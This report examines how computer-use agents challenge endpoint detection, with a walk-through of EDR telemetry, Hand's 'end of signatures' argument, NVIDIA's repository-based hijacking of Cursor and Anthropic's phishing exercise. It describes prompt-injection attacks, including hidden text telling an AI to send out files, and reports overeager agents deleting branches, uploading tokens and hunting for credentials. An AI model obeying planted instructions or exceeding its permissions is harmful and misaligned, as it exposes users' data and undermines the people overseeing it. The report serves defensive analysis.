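# Computer-use agents and the limits of signature-based endpoint detection

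## How computer-use agents work and how endpoint security looks for intruders

A computer-use agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, operates a computer for a user. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent opens files, runs commands or moves the mouse until the job is done. It usually works on the user's own machine and under the user's login. Programmers were the first to adopt these agents, and AI companies now also sell them for general office work.

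Endpoint security is much older than computer-use agents. An endpoint is a computer that people work on, such as a laptop or desktop. Organisations install software on these machines to detect intruders, and the standard product today is endpoint detection and response (EDR), which records what programs do, raises alerts and can block actions. According to IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?*, the research firm Gartner first recognised the category in 2013, and EDR is meant to catch threats that get past antivirus software. The designers of these products expected either an employee or an intruder to be behind activity on a machine, and a language model working for an employee doesn't fit either description very well.

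### The agent's loop

The language model in an agent takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. It doesn't act on the computer directly. A separate, ordinary program, which developers call the harness, runs on the user's machine and carries out the actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, explains how the two work together in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, instructions from the developer, a list of the tools the model may ask for, and a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder. It then sends the prompt over the internet to a server that runs the model.

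The model then replies with either a message to the user, which ends the agent's turn, or a request for a tool call, such as running a particular command. The harness runs the command locally, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message instead of requesting another tool call. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single user message.

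Suppose a user asks such an agent to find the latest draft of a supplier contract and report its notice period. The model first requests a list of the files in the Documents folder. The harness returns the list, which includes no contract. The model then requests a search of the Downloads folder for file names containing "contract", and the search finds two drafts. The newer one is a word-processor file, so the model has the harness convert it to plain text, reads the result, finds the clause and writes its answer. No one specified these steps in advance. If the user made the same request tomorrow, the agent might begin by searching the whole disk, because the model chooses each step anew based on the last result. This variation in what the same agent does when given the same request is called nondeterminism.

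Some agents work through the screen instead of through commands. Anthropic's documentation for Claude, *Computer use tool*, lists 17 actions that the model can request, including taking a screenshot, clicking, scrolling and typing. The model can request several actions at once, to be run in order. If one fails, the harness skips the rest and reports the failure, and the model makes a new plan. Failing and trying something else is therefore part of how an agent normally works, which matters for security software that treats repeated failed attempts as a warning sign.

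NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* defines a computer-use agent as any agent that can act on a machine by itself "with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user", however it acts. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a Microsoft study by Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), covers agents that operate software through a browser or a virtual machine, with OpenAI's browser agent Operator as its main example. NVIDIA's definition is more useful for endpoint security because the harm an agent can do depends on what it can access. An agent that clicks through programs in an empty virtual machine, the isolated set-up that Anthropic tells developers to use, can do little harm to anyone's files. But even an agent that only types commands can reach whatever an employee can reach if it runs on that employee's laptop.

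In practice, an agent's permissions are often somewhat narrower than the user's. Codex, for example, runs its own commands in a sandbox, which limits the folders the agent may write to and determines when it must ask first. Bolin adds that the sandbox covers only Codex's built-in command tool, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere must supply their own restrictions.

NVIDIA's definition also covers coding agents, which can do much more than write code. *The Era of Semantic Security* (Hand, 2025) points out that a coding agent's tools are for reading files, writing files, executing commands and using a browser, and that none of these has much to do with code. The agent is a coding assistant because of its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's request. With different instructions, the same program will sort invoices or read email. Hand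 writes for Origin, a company that sells endpoint security, and so has a reason to stress how much these agents can do, but Anthropic makes the same observation as a selling point. Its *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (September 2025) reports that Anthropic's own staff had been using its coding agent, Claude Code, for research, video creation and note-taking, and that the company was renaming the underlying developer kit to match. Coding agents can do this other work because a program that can run commands can start nearly any other program on the machine, and can write a new one if nothing suitable is there.

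In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, which plans and carries out office tasks in a folder the user gives it access to, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026). Later that year, both Cowork and Claude Code gained the ability to control the desktop. Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer* describes Cowork as a version of Claude Code for more casual users.

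### What a detector records

An EDR product relies on a sensor, a small program on each endpoint that sends data to a central store. The sensor in Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, a widely used EDR product, collects information about running programs, network activity, logins, and changes to files and to the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings). Microsoft keeps this data for six months so that an analyst can trace an attack back to its beginning.

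Most investigations start from processes. A process is a running program, and when one program starts another, the first becomes the parent of the second, so the processes on a machine form a tree. Microsoft's *DeviceProcessEvents*, a reference page from 2024, lists what Defender stores each time a new process begins. The entry gives the time, the program's file name and folder, the account it runs under, and the command line, which is the full text of the command that started it. It also gives hashes of the program file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it can identify the file because different contents practically always give different strings. The entry repeats most of these details for the parent process and also names the parent's own parent, so one row covers three generations of processes.

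Separate tables hold network connections, sign-ins, registry changes and file events. Elastic, whose software imports this data, lists many more tables in its *Microsoft Defender XDR integration*, but these are the ones relevant to agents.

Microsoft does not intend Defender to log every operation, and the sensor limits what it records when the same event repeats at a high rate. Microsoft's *DeviceFileEvents* describes the file table as covering the creation and modification of files and "other file system events", but does not mention file reads. An agent that reads a document may therefore leave no file event, and an analyst would have to infer the read from the command that performed it.

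Here is the search for the contract again, set beside the traces that a detector of this kind could plausibly collect.

| Step in the agent's work | What the detector can record |
|---|---|
| The user types the request and the harness sends it to the model | A network connection from the agent's process to the model provider's server |
| The harness lists the Documents folder | A command shell that starts under the agent's process, with its command line, the time and the user's account name |
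| The harness searches Downloads for "contract" | Another process under the same parent, with the search term in its command line |
| The harness converts the newer draft to plain text | A conversion program that starts, and a new temporary file |
| The model reads the text and answers the user | More traffic to the model provider, and perhaps one further short-lived process |

The right-hand column does not include the user's request. Microsoft's process table has several dozen fields, and none is meant for recording what the user wanted. The agent sends the request to the model provider, but a connection record identifies the two ends of the connection and not its contents, which are normally encrypted. The command-line field will contain the request if the user includes it in the command that starts the agent, but not if they type it into an agent that is already running.

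An analyst with these rows could establish that a program running under an employee's account searched for files with "contract" in the name and made a plain-text copy of one. A thief in control of the agent could produce the same rows. To tell the two apart, the analyst would need the task context, meaning what the user asked for and how each action relates to that request. The harness has this information, since it sends the conversation so far back to the model at every round, but the detector does not collect it.

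The account name is not much help either, because the agent works under the user's login and its actions carry the user's name. Jones and colleagues conclude that the systems receiving those actions cannot reliably distinguish them from the user's own. On an endpoint, the process tree helps at least with agents that run commands, because the agent's process will normally be somewhere above the command in the tree. It probably helps less with an agent that works through the screen, because when the agent double-clicks a document, the word processor may well open just as it would for a person.

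### How a detector decides

After collecting events, the product has to decide which of them deserve an alert. The oldest method is to compare files with a list of signatures. A file signature is a stored pattern, such as a hash or a characteristic sequence of bytes, that identifies a known malicious file. The comparison is fast and rarely wrong about a file on the list. It doesn't help against a file that nobody has examined yet, and an attacker who alters a malicious program even slightly gives it a new hash.

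A behavioural rule describes an action, so it applies whether or not anyone has seen the program before. *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), by the security company Sophos, gives several examples. One Sophos rule blocks any process that uses Windows' built-in data protection feature to decrypt the credentials saved in a browser. Another covers programs, other than trusted installers, that write to the startup folder, whose contents Windows runs each time the user logs in. Some rules block the action immediately, and others silently record it so that the product can group it with what happens next.

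Behavioural rules cover far more than file signatures do, but they match what a program does, regardless of why. Sophos describes an agent that decrypted saved browser data while automating a browser session. The company thought this was almost certainly benign, but also that the rule was right to fire. An alert on activity that was not an attack is a false positive, and the number of false positives depends heavily on how often legitimate programs do what the rule describes.

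In the third method, the product learns what is usual for a given user, program or machine and raises an alert when something departs from this baseline, so it needs no description of an attack. Microsoft describes this as evaluating how processes, people and systems behave over time. If a computer in the accounts department has never run a command shell and then runs forty in an hour, that is a departure, whatever the commands were. A newly installed agent could cause this. After some weeks, the baseline might come to include the agent's usual activity, and an intruder working through the agent would then stand out less.

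Real products combine all of these. The contract search would probably pass the first two, because every program involved is legitimate and nobody writes a rule to block users from looking through their own Downloads folder. It might still depart from a baseline, depending on the machine.

People in the field use the word "signature" in two senses. When Microsoft says that EDR analyses patterns of behaviour "rather than relying only on known signatures", it means file signatures. Hand uses the word much more broadly, for any pattern that depends on somebody having predicted what malicious activity looks like, and that includes behavioural rules. The claim that agents defeat signatures is close to trivial in the narrow sense, because an agent is a legitimate program that uses other legitimate programs, so there was never a malicious file to match. In the wide sense, the claim covers much of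 what EDR does and would be serious if true.

In this report, "signature-based detection" means detection by any pattern written in advance, which includes both file signatures and behavioural rules. Cases where an author means only file signatures are noted. The term excludes learned baselines, which nobody writes in advance, though they have their own difficulties with a program whose behaviour varies from one run to the next.

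### Why detection moved from files to behaviour

Attackers, rather than agents, started the move away from file signatures when they stopped bringing files with them. An operating system comes with many tools for administrators, which can download files, run scripts, list accounts and connect to other machines. Intruders can use these tools too, a practice called "living off the land". NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024), a press release from the American signals intelligence agency, defines it as the use of tools already on a system in place of malicious code. A file signature cannot help here because the tool is part of the operating system and its hash is the same on every healthy computer. A detector that blocked it would stop the administrators from working.

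Stolen logins have much the same effect. An intruder who signs in with an employee's password doesn't need to break anything, and the record shows a valid account doing what it is allowed to do.

According to the security company CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), 82 per cent of the company's detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51 per cent in 2020. CrowdStrike connects this with attackers who use valid credentials, trusted login procedures and approved links between cloud services. The figure covers only what one vendor detected among its own customers, and some of that activity took place in cloud services rather than on endpoints, so it is not an estimate of how most attacks in the world proceed. Because CrowdStrike detected these intrusions without a malicious file to go on, the figure is evidence both that file signatures are insufficient and that other methods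 can work.

They do not work automatically. The NSA's press release accompanied guidance led by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, with British and other American partners. *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (living off the land) lists several weaknesses, including reliance on EDR systems that nobody has tuned to the organisation, which may not raise an alert when an intruder uses built-in tools. Another is logging that is not detailed enough to distinguish an intruder's actions from an administrator's. The agencies also mention the difficulty of finding a small amount of malicious activity in a large volume of logs.

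In February 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, defenders already had to distinguish administrators from intruders who used the same tools under equally valid accounts. They did so largely by looking at how each group tends to behave. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, attackers' use of valid logins and trusted tools pushed defenders to rely on behaviour, and agents are a problem because they now behave like attackers for ordinary reasons. An agent uses built-in tools because they are available and a valid login because its user gave it one.

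### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A harmless agent might resemble an attacker, but an agent can also end up working for one. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. When the agent fetches that text from a web page, document or other source while working, NVIDIA's researchers and others call it indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never communicates with the agent directly.

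This is possible because the agent's loop puts every tool result into the same prompt as the user's request. Codex labels the messages in its prompt by role to indicate how much weight the model should give each, with the system's and developer's instructions ahead of the user's. But the model reads everything as one long text, and the labels guide it without enforcing that order. Agents that look at the screen are also exposed to words in images, and Jones and colleagues note that a filter that inspects only the text of a page will miss them. The attacker in their study cannot tamper with the model or the agent's software and needs only to supply content for the agent to come across.

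Anthropic warns developers that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds in content, even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company has trained the model to resist such commands, and it also runs classifiers, smaller models that scan screenshots and other tool results for suspicious text. When a classifier finds some, it prompts the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic still advises developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data, which suggests it does not consider the problem solved.

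Security engineers knew of a similar problem long before language models existed. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its users could tell the compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, which file to put debugging notes in. The compiler also recorded usage in a billing file, which it had permission to change and ordinary users did not. According to the lecture slides in UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler was allowed to write to that file.

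The compiler had worked as designed, and nobody had broken in. But it acted with both its own permissions and the user's, and the check did not account for whose behalf it was acting on. A confused deputy is a trusted program that somebody tricks into using its authority for their own ends. Hand describes every agent as a potential confused deputy. The comparison holds well, although the roles differ slightly. The compiler used its own authority on behalf of a user who lacked it, whereas a hijacked agent (a legitimate agent carrying out an attacker's instructions) uses its user's authority on behalf of the attacker.

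Suppose the draft contract had come from outside the company and contained a line of text, too small for a person to notice, that told any AI system reading it to send the other files in the folder to some address. If the agent complied, the operating system would allow it, because the user has permission to read and send those files. The detector's record would match that of the innocent search until the agent read the draft. After that, it might show a connection to a server the user never mentioned, and perhaps several more files opened. The connection is the most promising thing for a detector to catch, provided it has some basis for flagging the destination as unusual, but agents connect to many different servers in their ordinary work.

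## The 2025 argument that agents defeat signature-based detection

A detector cannot easily distinguish an innocent agent from a hijacked one if it records the same events for both. In his essay of 26 November 2025, subtitled "Computer Use Agents and the End of Signatures", Hand adds that nobody can predict which events an agent will produce. He concludes that patterns written in advance no longer work.

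Hand's employer, the endpoint security company Origin, has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The company was called Prelude until July 2026, when Thompson (2026) called it "the endpoint AI observability company" in *Prelude is now Origin*. Origin's brand guide bases the company's identity on the move from "old-world signatures" to context. Hand may still be right, but this interest is a reason to check each step of his argument separately.

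### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from the claim that an agent is more useful the more of the computer it can reach, because its user no longer has to remember where anything is. When an agent can't finish a task, it asks for more access, and a user who wants the job done clicks "allow". Hand is thinking of people in marketing or accounts, who have never had to consider what letting a program read a whole disk means. Developers are working on sandboxes and on permissions that expire, but he doubts that users will accept a less capable agent for more safety.

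Origin built a small research app called Terminator to show what broad access allows. With it, a local agent read a sensitive business conversation in the iMessage app on a user's laptop. The agent used access it already had, so it needed no malware or software flaw. The demonstration shows what such an agent can do, but not how many users grant that much access.

Hand's next premise is that good and bad uses look the same at the operating-system level. A thief could have produced the same record as the contract search, for example. Only the context differs, and he says existing tools have no way to account for it.

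He also writes that an agent asked five times to "analyze the financial data" might come up with five different plans. It might use a Python library once, export the figures to Excel the next time, and later write its own program. Agents also retry when they fail. One might try five ways to read a file before succeeding on the sixth, which leaves a trail similar to that of an intruder testing what an account can open. Sysdig, another security vendor, extends the point to learned baselines, which assume that a program's code limits what the program can do, an assumption that doesn't fit coding agents well.

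Hand concludes that defenders would need thousands of signatures just to cover simple, routine work, and that an agent's next run might still do something new. He wants detectors to check whether the user requested the access, whether it fits the user's role and usual activity, whether the timing makes sense, and what happens to the data afterwards.

The premises about identical events and about variation are independent. If an innocent run and a malicious run produce the same events, a signature will match both or neither, even if the agent takes the same route every time. Variation matters only when the detector has to recognise each route. Defenders normally write signatures for things that deserve an alert, so it's odd to speak of signatures for routine work. The number of routine routes would matter a great deal to a defender who listed permitted behaviour and raised an alert on everything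 else, but ordinary signatures depend on how many ways an agent could do something harmful.

### PowerShell and AMSI

Hand sees the closest historical parallel in PowerShell, a scripting language and command-line tool that comes with Windows. Administrators use it to manage machines and automate repetitive work. Attackers adopted it because it was already installed, its legitimate uses made malicious use harder to spot, and its scripts could run entirely in memory without leaving a malicious program on the disk. It was also pleasant to work with. In Microsoft's *PowerShell ♥ the Blue Team* (2015), PowerShell's developers asked why an attacker would bother with error-prone C++ when an elegant scripting language could do the same thing.

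Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes why antivirus products had trouble with these scripts. Vendors could write a signature for the text of a known malicious script, so attackers disguised the text and had the script restore its real instructions as it ran. Vendors built products that could undo the simpler disguises, and attackers moved to harder ones. Eventually most signatures for malicious scripts matched the disguises themselves. But some disguises resemble what legitimate scripts do, so signatures for those would have caused too many false positives.

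AMSI, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 10 in 2015, lets antivirus products scan scripts that arrive disguised. PowerShell can only run a script in plain form, and at that point it passes the plain text to the antivirus product registered on the machine, which scans it and returns a verdict. This also works for code that a script generates while running and for commands that someone types by hand. For macros, the small programs inside documents, Microsoft Office logs calls to the operating system. If a macro makes a call that Microsoft considers high-risk, Office halts the macro and sends the log through AMSI for scanning.

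Hand calls AMSI a speed bump. It caught the most obvious attacks, but attackers developed dozens of ways around it. According to Hand, defenders came to view every use of PowerShell as malicious and made exceptions case by case, which was practical because PowerShell had a limited range of uses. The underlying problem was that administrators and intruders used PowerShell in the same ways, and AMSI can't evaluate intent. Hand thinks today's prompt filters and safety classifiers repeat AMSI's approach and will fail in the same way.

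His account leaves out much of the response to PowerShell. Microsoft's 2015 post also introduced a log of every piece of code that PowerShell runs, including code generated at run time, and improved its transcripts of commands and their output. Investigators can use these records to work out later what happened, whereas a scanner has to classify code immediately. Government agencies did not advise treating all PowerShell as malicious either. *Keeping PowerShell* (2022), by NSA, CISA and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommended that organisations keep the tool, configure it properly and monitor it, because blocking it would hamper defenders and stop parts of Windows from working. The agencies added that organisations had to turn on the detailed logs, which were off by default.

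Patterns written in advance also still detect PowerShell abuse. The security company Red Canary says one of its most common ways of detecting this abuse is a rule for commands that download web content and run it.

PowerShell resembles agents in the respect that matters most to Hand. Both are legitimate tools that an organisation wants to keep, and an attacker's use of either can look just like an employee's. AMSI coped rather well with variation, because differently obfuscated scripts all resolved to the same plain text, which an ordinary signature could match. But it could not distinguish a permitted script from a malicious one when their plain text was the same. PowerShell's history therefore supports the premise about identical events better than the premise about variation.

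Agents also differ from PowerShell in other ways. An unobfuscated script largely determines what PowerShell will do, so scanning it is useful. A request to an agent sets only the goal, so scanning "analyze the financial data" reveals little about the commands that will follow. An agent may also follow instructions in a document it was only supposed to read, while PowerShell treats a document as data unless a script makes it do otherwise.

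AMSI also has gaps that matter more with agents. Microsoft notes that it doesn't currently support Python, which one of the routes in Hand's example uses. Hand also says that people use agents for far more kinds of work than they ever used PowerShell for, so investigating every use is no longer practical. Script logs may be the more useful precedent. An agent's harness holds the user's request and every tool call, and a protected record of both could help an investigator in much the same way.

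### How many signatures would be needed

Hand doesn't explain how he arrives at thousands of signatures. The following example is hypothetical, and neither it nor the conclusion comes from Hand or any other published source.

If a hijacked agent needs five steps to steal saved passwords and can do each step in four ways, it has 4^5, or 1,024, possible routes. If each signature describes one complete route, the defender needs 1,024 signatures, and a sixth step would raise the number to 4,096. On that assumption, Hand's "thousands" is about right.

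But a detection rule can match a single event, such as a process starting with a particular command, rather than a complete route. A defender who writes one rule for each way of doing each step needs only 4 × 5 = 20 rules. If every route has to read the same password file, one rule that detects reads of that file covers all 1,024 routes. The agent can open the file with any existing program or write a new one, but it still has to read the passwords from somewhere to copy them.

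The same rule also fires on reads that the user permitted. Suppose that in the month before a company adopts agents, programs other than the browser read the file four times, and two of these reads are thefts. The rule raises four alerts. In a month after the company adopts agents, the agents read the file 196 times for legitimate work. Other programs again read it four times, and two of those reads are thefts. The rule now raises 200 alerts. Its recall, the share of attacks that set off an alert, is still 100 per cent, but its precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, has dropped from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

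Writing 1,024 separate signatures wouldn't restore precision. If innocent and malicious runs take the same routes, as Hand believes, those signatures would fire on the same 200 reads. Variety in routes therefore defeats rules that match specific routes, while rules that match unavoidable steps keep their coverage but lose precision. Hand's statement that signature-based detection "completely falls apart" fits the route rules much better than the step rules.

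The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, has published a method for writing rules that relies on a similar distinction. The method ranks the things a rule can look for on five levels, from values that an attacker can change at will, such as a file's name, up to "invariant behaviors", which an attacker cannot avoid however they carry out the attack.

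The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Build a Robust Detection* applies this to scheduled tasks, a Windows feature that runs programs at set times and that attackers also use. Every method of creating a task writes to the same two places in the Windows registry. A rule that watches those places is extremely hard to evade, but it is also very noisy, because administrators and ordinary software schedule tasks too. The centre settles on watching for a Windows event that most methods generate and excluding tasks known to be harmless, which misses some tasks but raises fewer false alarms.

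The centre warns that a broad exclusion gives an attacker somewhere to hide, and it advises defenders to base exclusions on details that an attacker can't freely choose. The command that a task runs is a better basis than the task's name, because anyone can pick a harmless-looking name. With agents, the obvious exclusion is the agent's own process. That would silence alerts on the 196 permitted reads in the example above, but also on any theft through a hijacked agent, because that agent runs as the same process.

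The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) calls a rule accurate if it produces few false positives and misses few attacks, and robust if it stays accurate when attackers find new ways to carry out a technique. These definitions allow mainly for changes in attackers' behaviour. The password rule in the example loses its accuracy because legitimate activity has changed, even though the attackers have done nothing differently.

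The example is also easier for the defender than many real situations. It assumes that the sensor records file reads, which Defender's documented file table doesn't mention, and that few programs have a legitimate reason to read the file. Stealing a draft from the Downloads folder also requires reading a file, but that file is an ordinary document, and a rule about such reads would trigger constantly. The defender would instead have to examine later activity, such as where the data goes.

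### Context before Hand's essay

Detection engineers were already working on context when Hand said that their tools had no concept of it. Six months earlier, *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) had defined an ambiguous technique as one whose observable characteristics aren't enough to determine intent. Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, who work at the MITRE centre, developed the method with Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks and other companies.

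The method uses intelligence about who is likely to attack the organisation and what else happened around the same time. For each event, it also considers who acted and with which privileges, what they did, when, and where in the network. Listing a machine's settings is unremarkable on its own, but several kinds of look-up involving the same user or system begin to form a pattern. The method lets a defender set the threshold for an alert.

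These headings cover most of Hand's questions about role, timing and the destination of the data, but not his question about whether the user asked for the access. A standard endpoint record doesn't contain that information. The AgentSentinel system is meant to provide it by checking an agent's actions against the user's request.

Agents probably weaken the older clues as well as the account name. An agent may run a burst of look-ups on one machine to learn about its environment, and a user can leave it working overnight. Cunningham and Feffer (2026) continue the research in *Context to Confidence* by scoring data sources on qualities such as precision, noise and how hard they are for an attacker to evade. They give no figures for how far this reduces false positives, and they invite defenders to try the scoring and report back.

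### Which premises can be measured

Several of Hand's premises can be measured, although he reports no measurements. His five plans for the financial data are only an illustration, but researchers can test whether an agent's plans vary by giving it the same task many times. Permission logs could show how much access people grant. Elastic provides a little evidence on this in its description of a July 2026 case, in which some of the coding-agent sessions on the laptop ran with a setting that skips approval prompts. Elastic says that developers turn such modes on for speed.

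CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report Executive Summary* (2026) reports that AI agents set off detection leads at 2.5 times the rate humans do. A lead is only something for an analyst to investigate, so the figure doesn't show how many were false alarms or how many rules an attacker could evade. Sophos counted a week of alerts from coding agents and considers its behavioural protections to be "working exactly as designed" when they fire on agents. Such alerts are what one would expect if the rules still detect the behaviour they were written to catch.

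The premise about identical events is partly a matter of definition. If context means whatever the sensor doesn't record, then only context can separate two runs with the same record. How often innocent and hijacked runs leave the same record is a factual question that depends on what the sensor collects. If it also stored the user's request, the two records might differ.

Hand also forecasts that users will keep choosing productivity over restrictions, that guardrails will be bypassed as AMSI has been, and that every local agent will come to look like an insider threat. Successful jailbreaks show that current guardrails are imperfect, but not that they are useless. AMSI still lets security vendors see scripts running in memory, despite its bypasses.

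Detection engineers do not appear to have published a direct reply to Hand, though Elastic's July 2026 case comes closest. On a developer's Mac, command shells started by Claude Code logged in to a web application through a public tunnelling service, made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed a startup item to keep the connection alive. Several of Elastic's existing rules fired, including one for AI tools that install software to run persistently, but no single rule covered the whole sequence.

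Elastic found that the data fit either an attack or a developer using an agent to run a private dashboard remotely. It advises analysts to keep such alerts on, not to close them just because a trusted agent started the process, and to reconstruct the whole session before judging it. This is close to Hand's call for context, but Elastic keeps the rules and uses their alerts to start investigations.

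Elastic's other examples show how narrow the difference can be. Claude Code sometimes reads its own login token from the Keychain, the Mac's password store, which looks alarming but is documented behaviour. An agent session in Cursor, another coding tool, tried to extract other services' login tokens from the Keychain, and endpoint controls blocked it.

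## A coding agent hijacked through a code repository

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, NVIDIA researchers showed how an outsider could take control of a developer's computer through its coding agent. They published a written account that October. The attacker never had the developer's password or contacted the developer. The attack went through a public code repository, a shared online store for a software project's code, and relied on an agent that could run commands without asking for permission.

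### The NVIDIA demonstration

The main target was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. On GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, outsiders can usually open an issue to report a problem with a public project, or a pull request to propose a change to its code. Cursor's system prompt included an instruction to read both, because they often explain how a project has changed, so the agent read text from strangers during normal work.

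The researchers created a fake data-analysis library. Posing as an outsider, they first opened an issue about a fault in a nonexistent feature, with a command that would supposedly reproduce it. The command actually downloaded and ran a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. When a user asked the demonstration version of Anthropic's computer-use agent to help with the project's open issues, it read the command from a screenshot and ran it. Anthropic had released that version with a warning about prompt injection and advice to run it only in isolation. Cursor's agent warned the user that the command would fetch and run code from elsewhere, and refused to run it.

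In their next attempt, the researchers moved the harmful part from the text into a package, a bundle of ready-made code. They opened a pull request that added this package, which contained code that runs during installation, to the ones the project already used. When the developer asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, the agent fetched the proposed changes and, to test them, installed the project's packages. This ran the attacker's code with the developer's permissions.

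NVIDIA presents both attempts as indirect prompt injection, but the one that succeeded against Cursor needed very little persuasion. Developers routinely install packages before they test a change, and one who did so by hand would have run the same code. The user, though, had asked only for a review, which a person can do by reading the pull request without running anything. The agent ran a stranger's code before anyone had looked at the package.

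The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work. The researchers chose the repository and the user's requests, and they assumed the user had turned on Cursor's auto-run feature. They also disguised their program until it got past basic Windows Defender protections, so file signatures didn't stop it. A full EDR product would have had more evidence to examine, such as a connection to an unfamiliar server and an installation that starts a script.

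Cursor has changed a good deal since then. Its recommended setting since May 2026 has been Auto-review, which Cursor's *Run Modes* describes. Actions the user has listed as trusted run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier, which is a second model, reviews the rest. The sandbox restricts a command's access to protected files and to servers. In principle, this would have let the agent install the package but blocked the program's connection to the attacker. However, the default list of permitted servers is long. It includes GitHub and the common package hosts, because developers need them constantly, and outsiders can publish material on many of them. Cursor warns that the classifier makes mistakes and that Auto-review is not a security boundary.

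In April 2026, OpenAI added a reviewer to Codex (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). In August, Anthropic made a comparable "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

Repositories have also given attackers a more direct way in. *How we contain Claude across products* describes flaws reported to Anthropic between mid-2025 and January 2026. A project folder can contain settings for Claude Code, including commands to run at startup, and Claude Code read these before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. A developer who opened a stranger's repository just to look at it could therefore run the stranger's commands. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer. What happened in NVIDIA's pull request is harder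 to fix because the agent was supposed to be able to perform each step.

### What an agent can reach

An intruder who gets into one computer normally has to look for passwords or software flaws to reach other systems. An agent, or a program it has started, begins with whatever access the user has already unlocked.

| What the agent can reach | Why it needs no stolen password or software flaw |
|---|---|
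| Documents | The operating system generally lets programs that the user starts open the user's files |
| Saved logins | Password stores often unlock when the user signs in, and then release logins to programs running under that account, sometimes after a further prompt |
| Open browser sessions | A website checks the password once and then recognises the browser by a token stored in it, so an agent that operates the browser is already signed in |
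| Mail | The mail program stays signed in, so an agent that operates it can read and send messages as the user |
| Cloud keys | Developers' tools often save access keys in the user's own folder, so that the developer doesn't have to sign in for every command |
| Internal systems | The laptop is already on the company's network, and many internal sites accept the user's existing sign-in |

Not every agent can reach all of this. A password manager with its own master password may be locked, and a bank may require a code from the user's phone before making a payment. An agent that only runs commands is also less able to use an open web page than one that controls the mouse.

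In an internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included, among routine set-up steps, instructions to read the employee's cloud keys and send them to an outside server. Claude did this in 24 of 25 repeats.

People tend to give agents more access as they find uses for it. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. Its developers now routinely grant that level of access, and the company says this makes them more productive.

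### Hijacked agents, intruders and overeager agents

In NVIDIA's demonstration, the attacker hijacked an agent that a user had asked to do a review. The agent's actions led to a break-in, so a check that compared them with the user's request might have caught the mismatch.

An intruder who has already entered the machine, perhaps with a stolen login, can instead open the agent installed there and type a request. This is a form of living off the land, except that the intruder doesn't need to know which built-in tools to use or where the user keeps anything, because the agent can work that out. Comparing the agent's actions with the request doesn't help, since the two match. Anthropic's phishing exercise was similar, except that the employee pasted in the attacker's request. The company concluded that its model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect, because they depend on what the user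 asked for. Only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the theft.

An agent can also overstep without any attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. A third hit a login error during a task and began searching settings files for other credentials.

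Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, in which the agent tries to complete the user's task but goes further than the user would approve. The company distinguishes it from honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy, and from a model pursuing its own goal, which Anthropic said it did not see in practice at the time. An overeager agent can be particularly confusing for an analyst because a thief would also search settings files for credentials. An alert on that search would count as a false positive, but most organisations would still want to know about the search.

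Giving the agent less access is the most direct remedy for all of these threats. An agent that can't read the cloud keys can't send them anywhere, whether the instruction came from a web page, an intruder or its own plan.

### Permission prompts and allowlists

A permission prompt is the simplest limit on an agent. The harness pauses before an action, shows the user the proposed action, and waits for an answer. At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most Claude Code users were developers, who could read a command and judge the risk.

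Prompts take time and attention, and users eventually stop paying attention to them. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But users do refuse things when they consider them properly, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

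Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

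The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the study to support a feature that replaces prompts. Even so, 13.6 per cent is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous. The command in NVIDIA's successful attack, by contrast, would have looked like a routine installation in a prompt, and even an attentive developer would have had little reason to refuse it without opening the package first.

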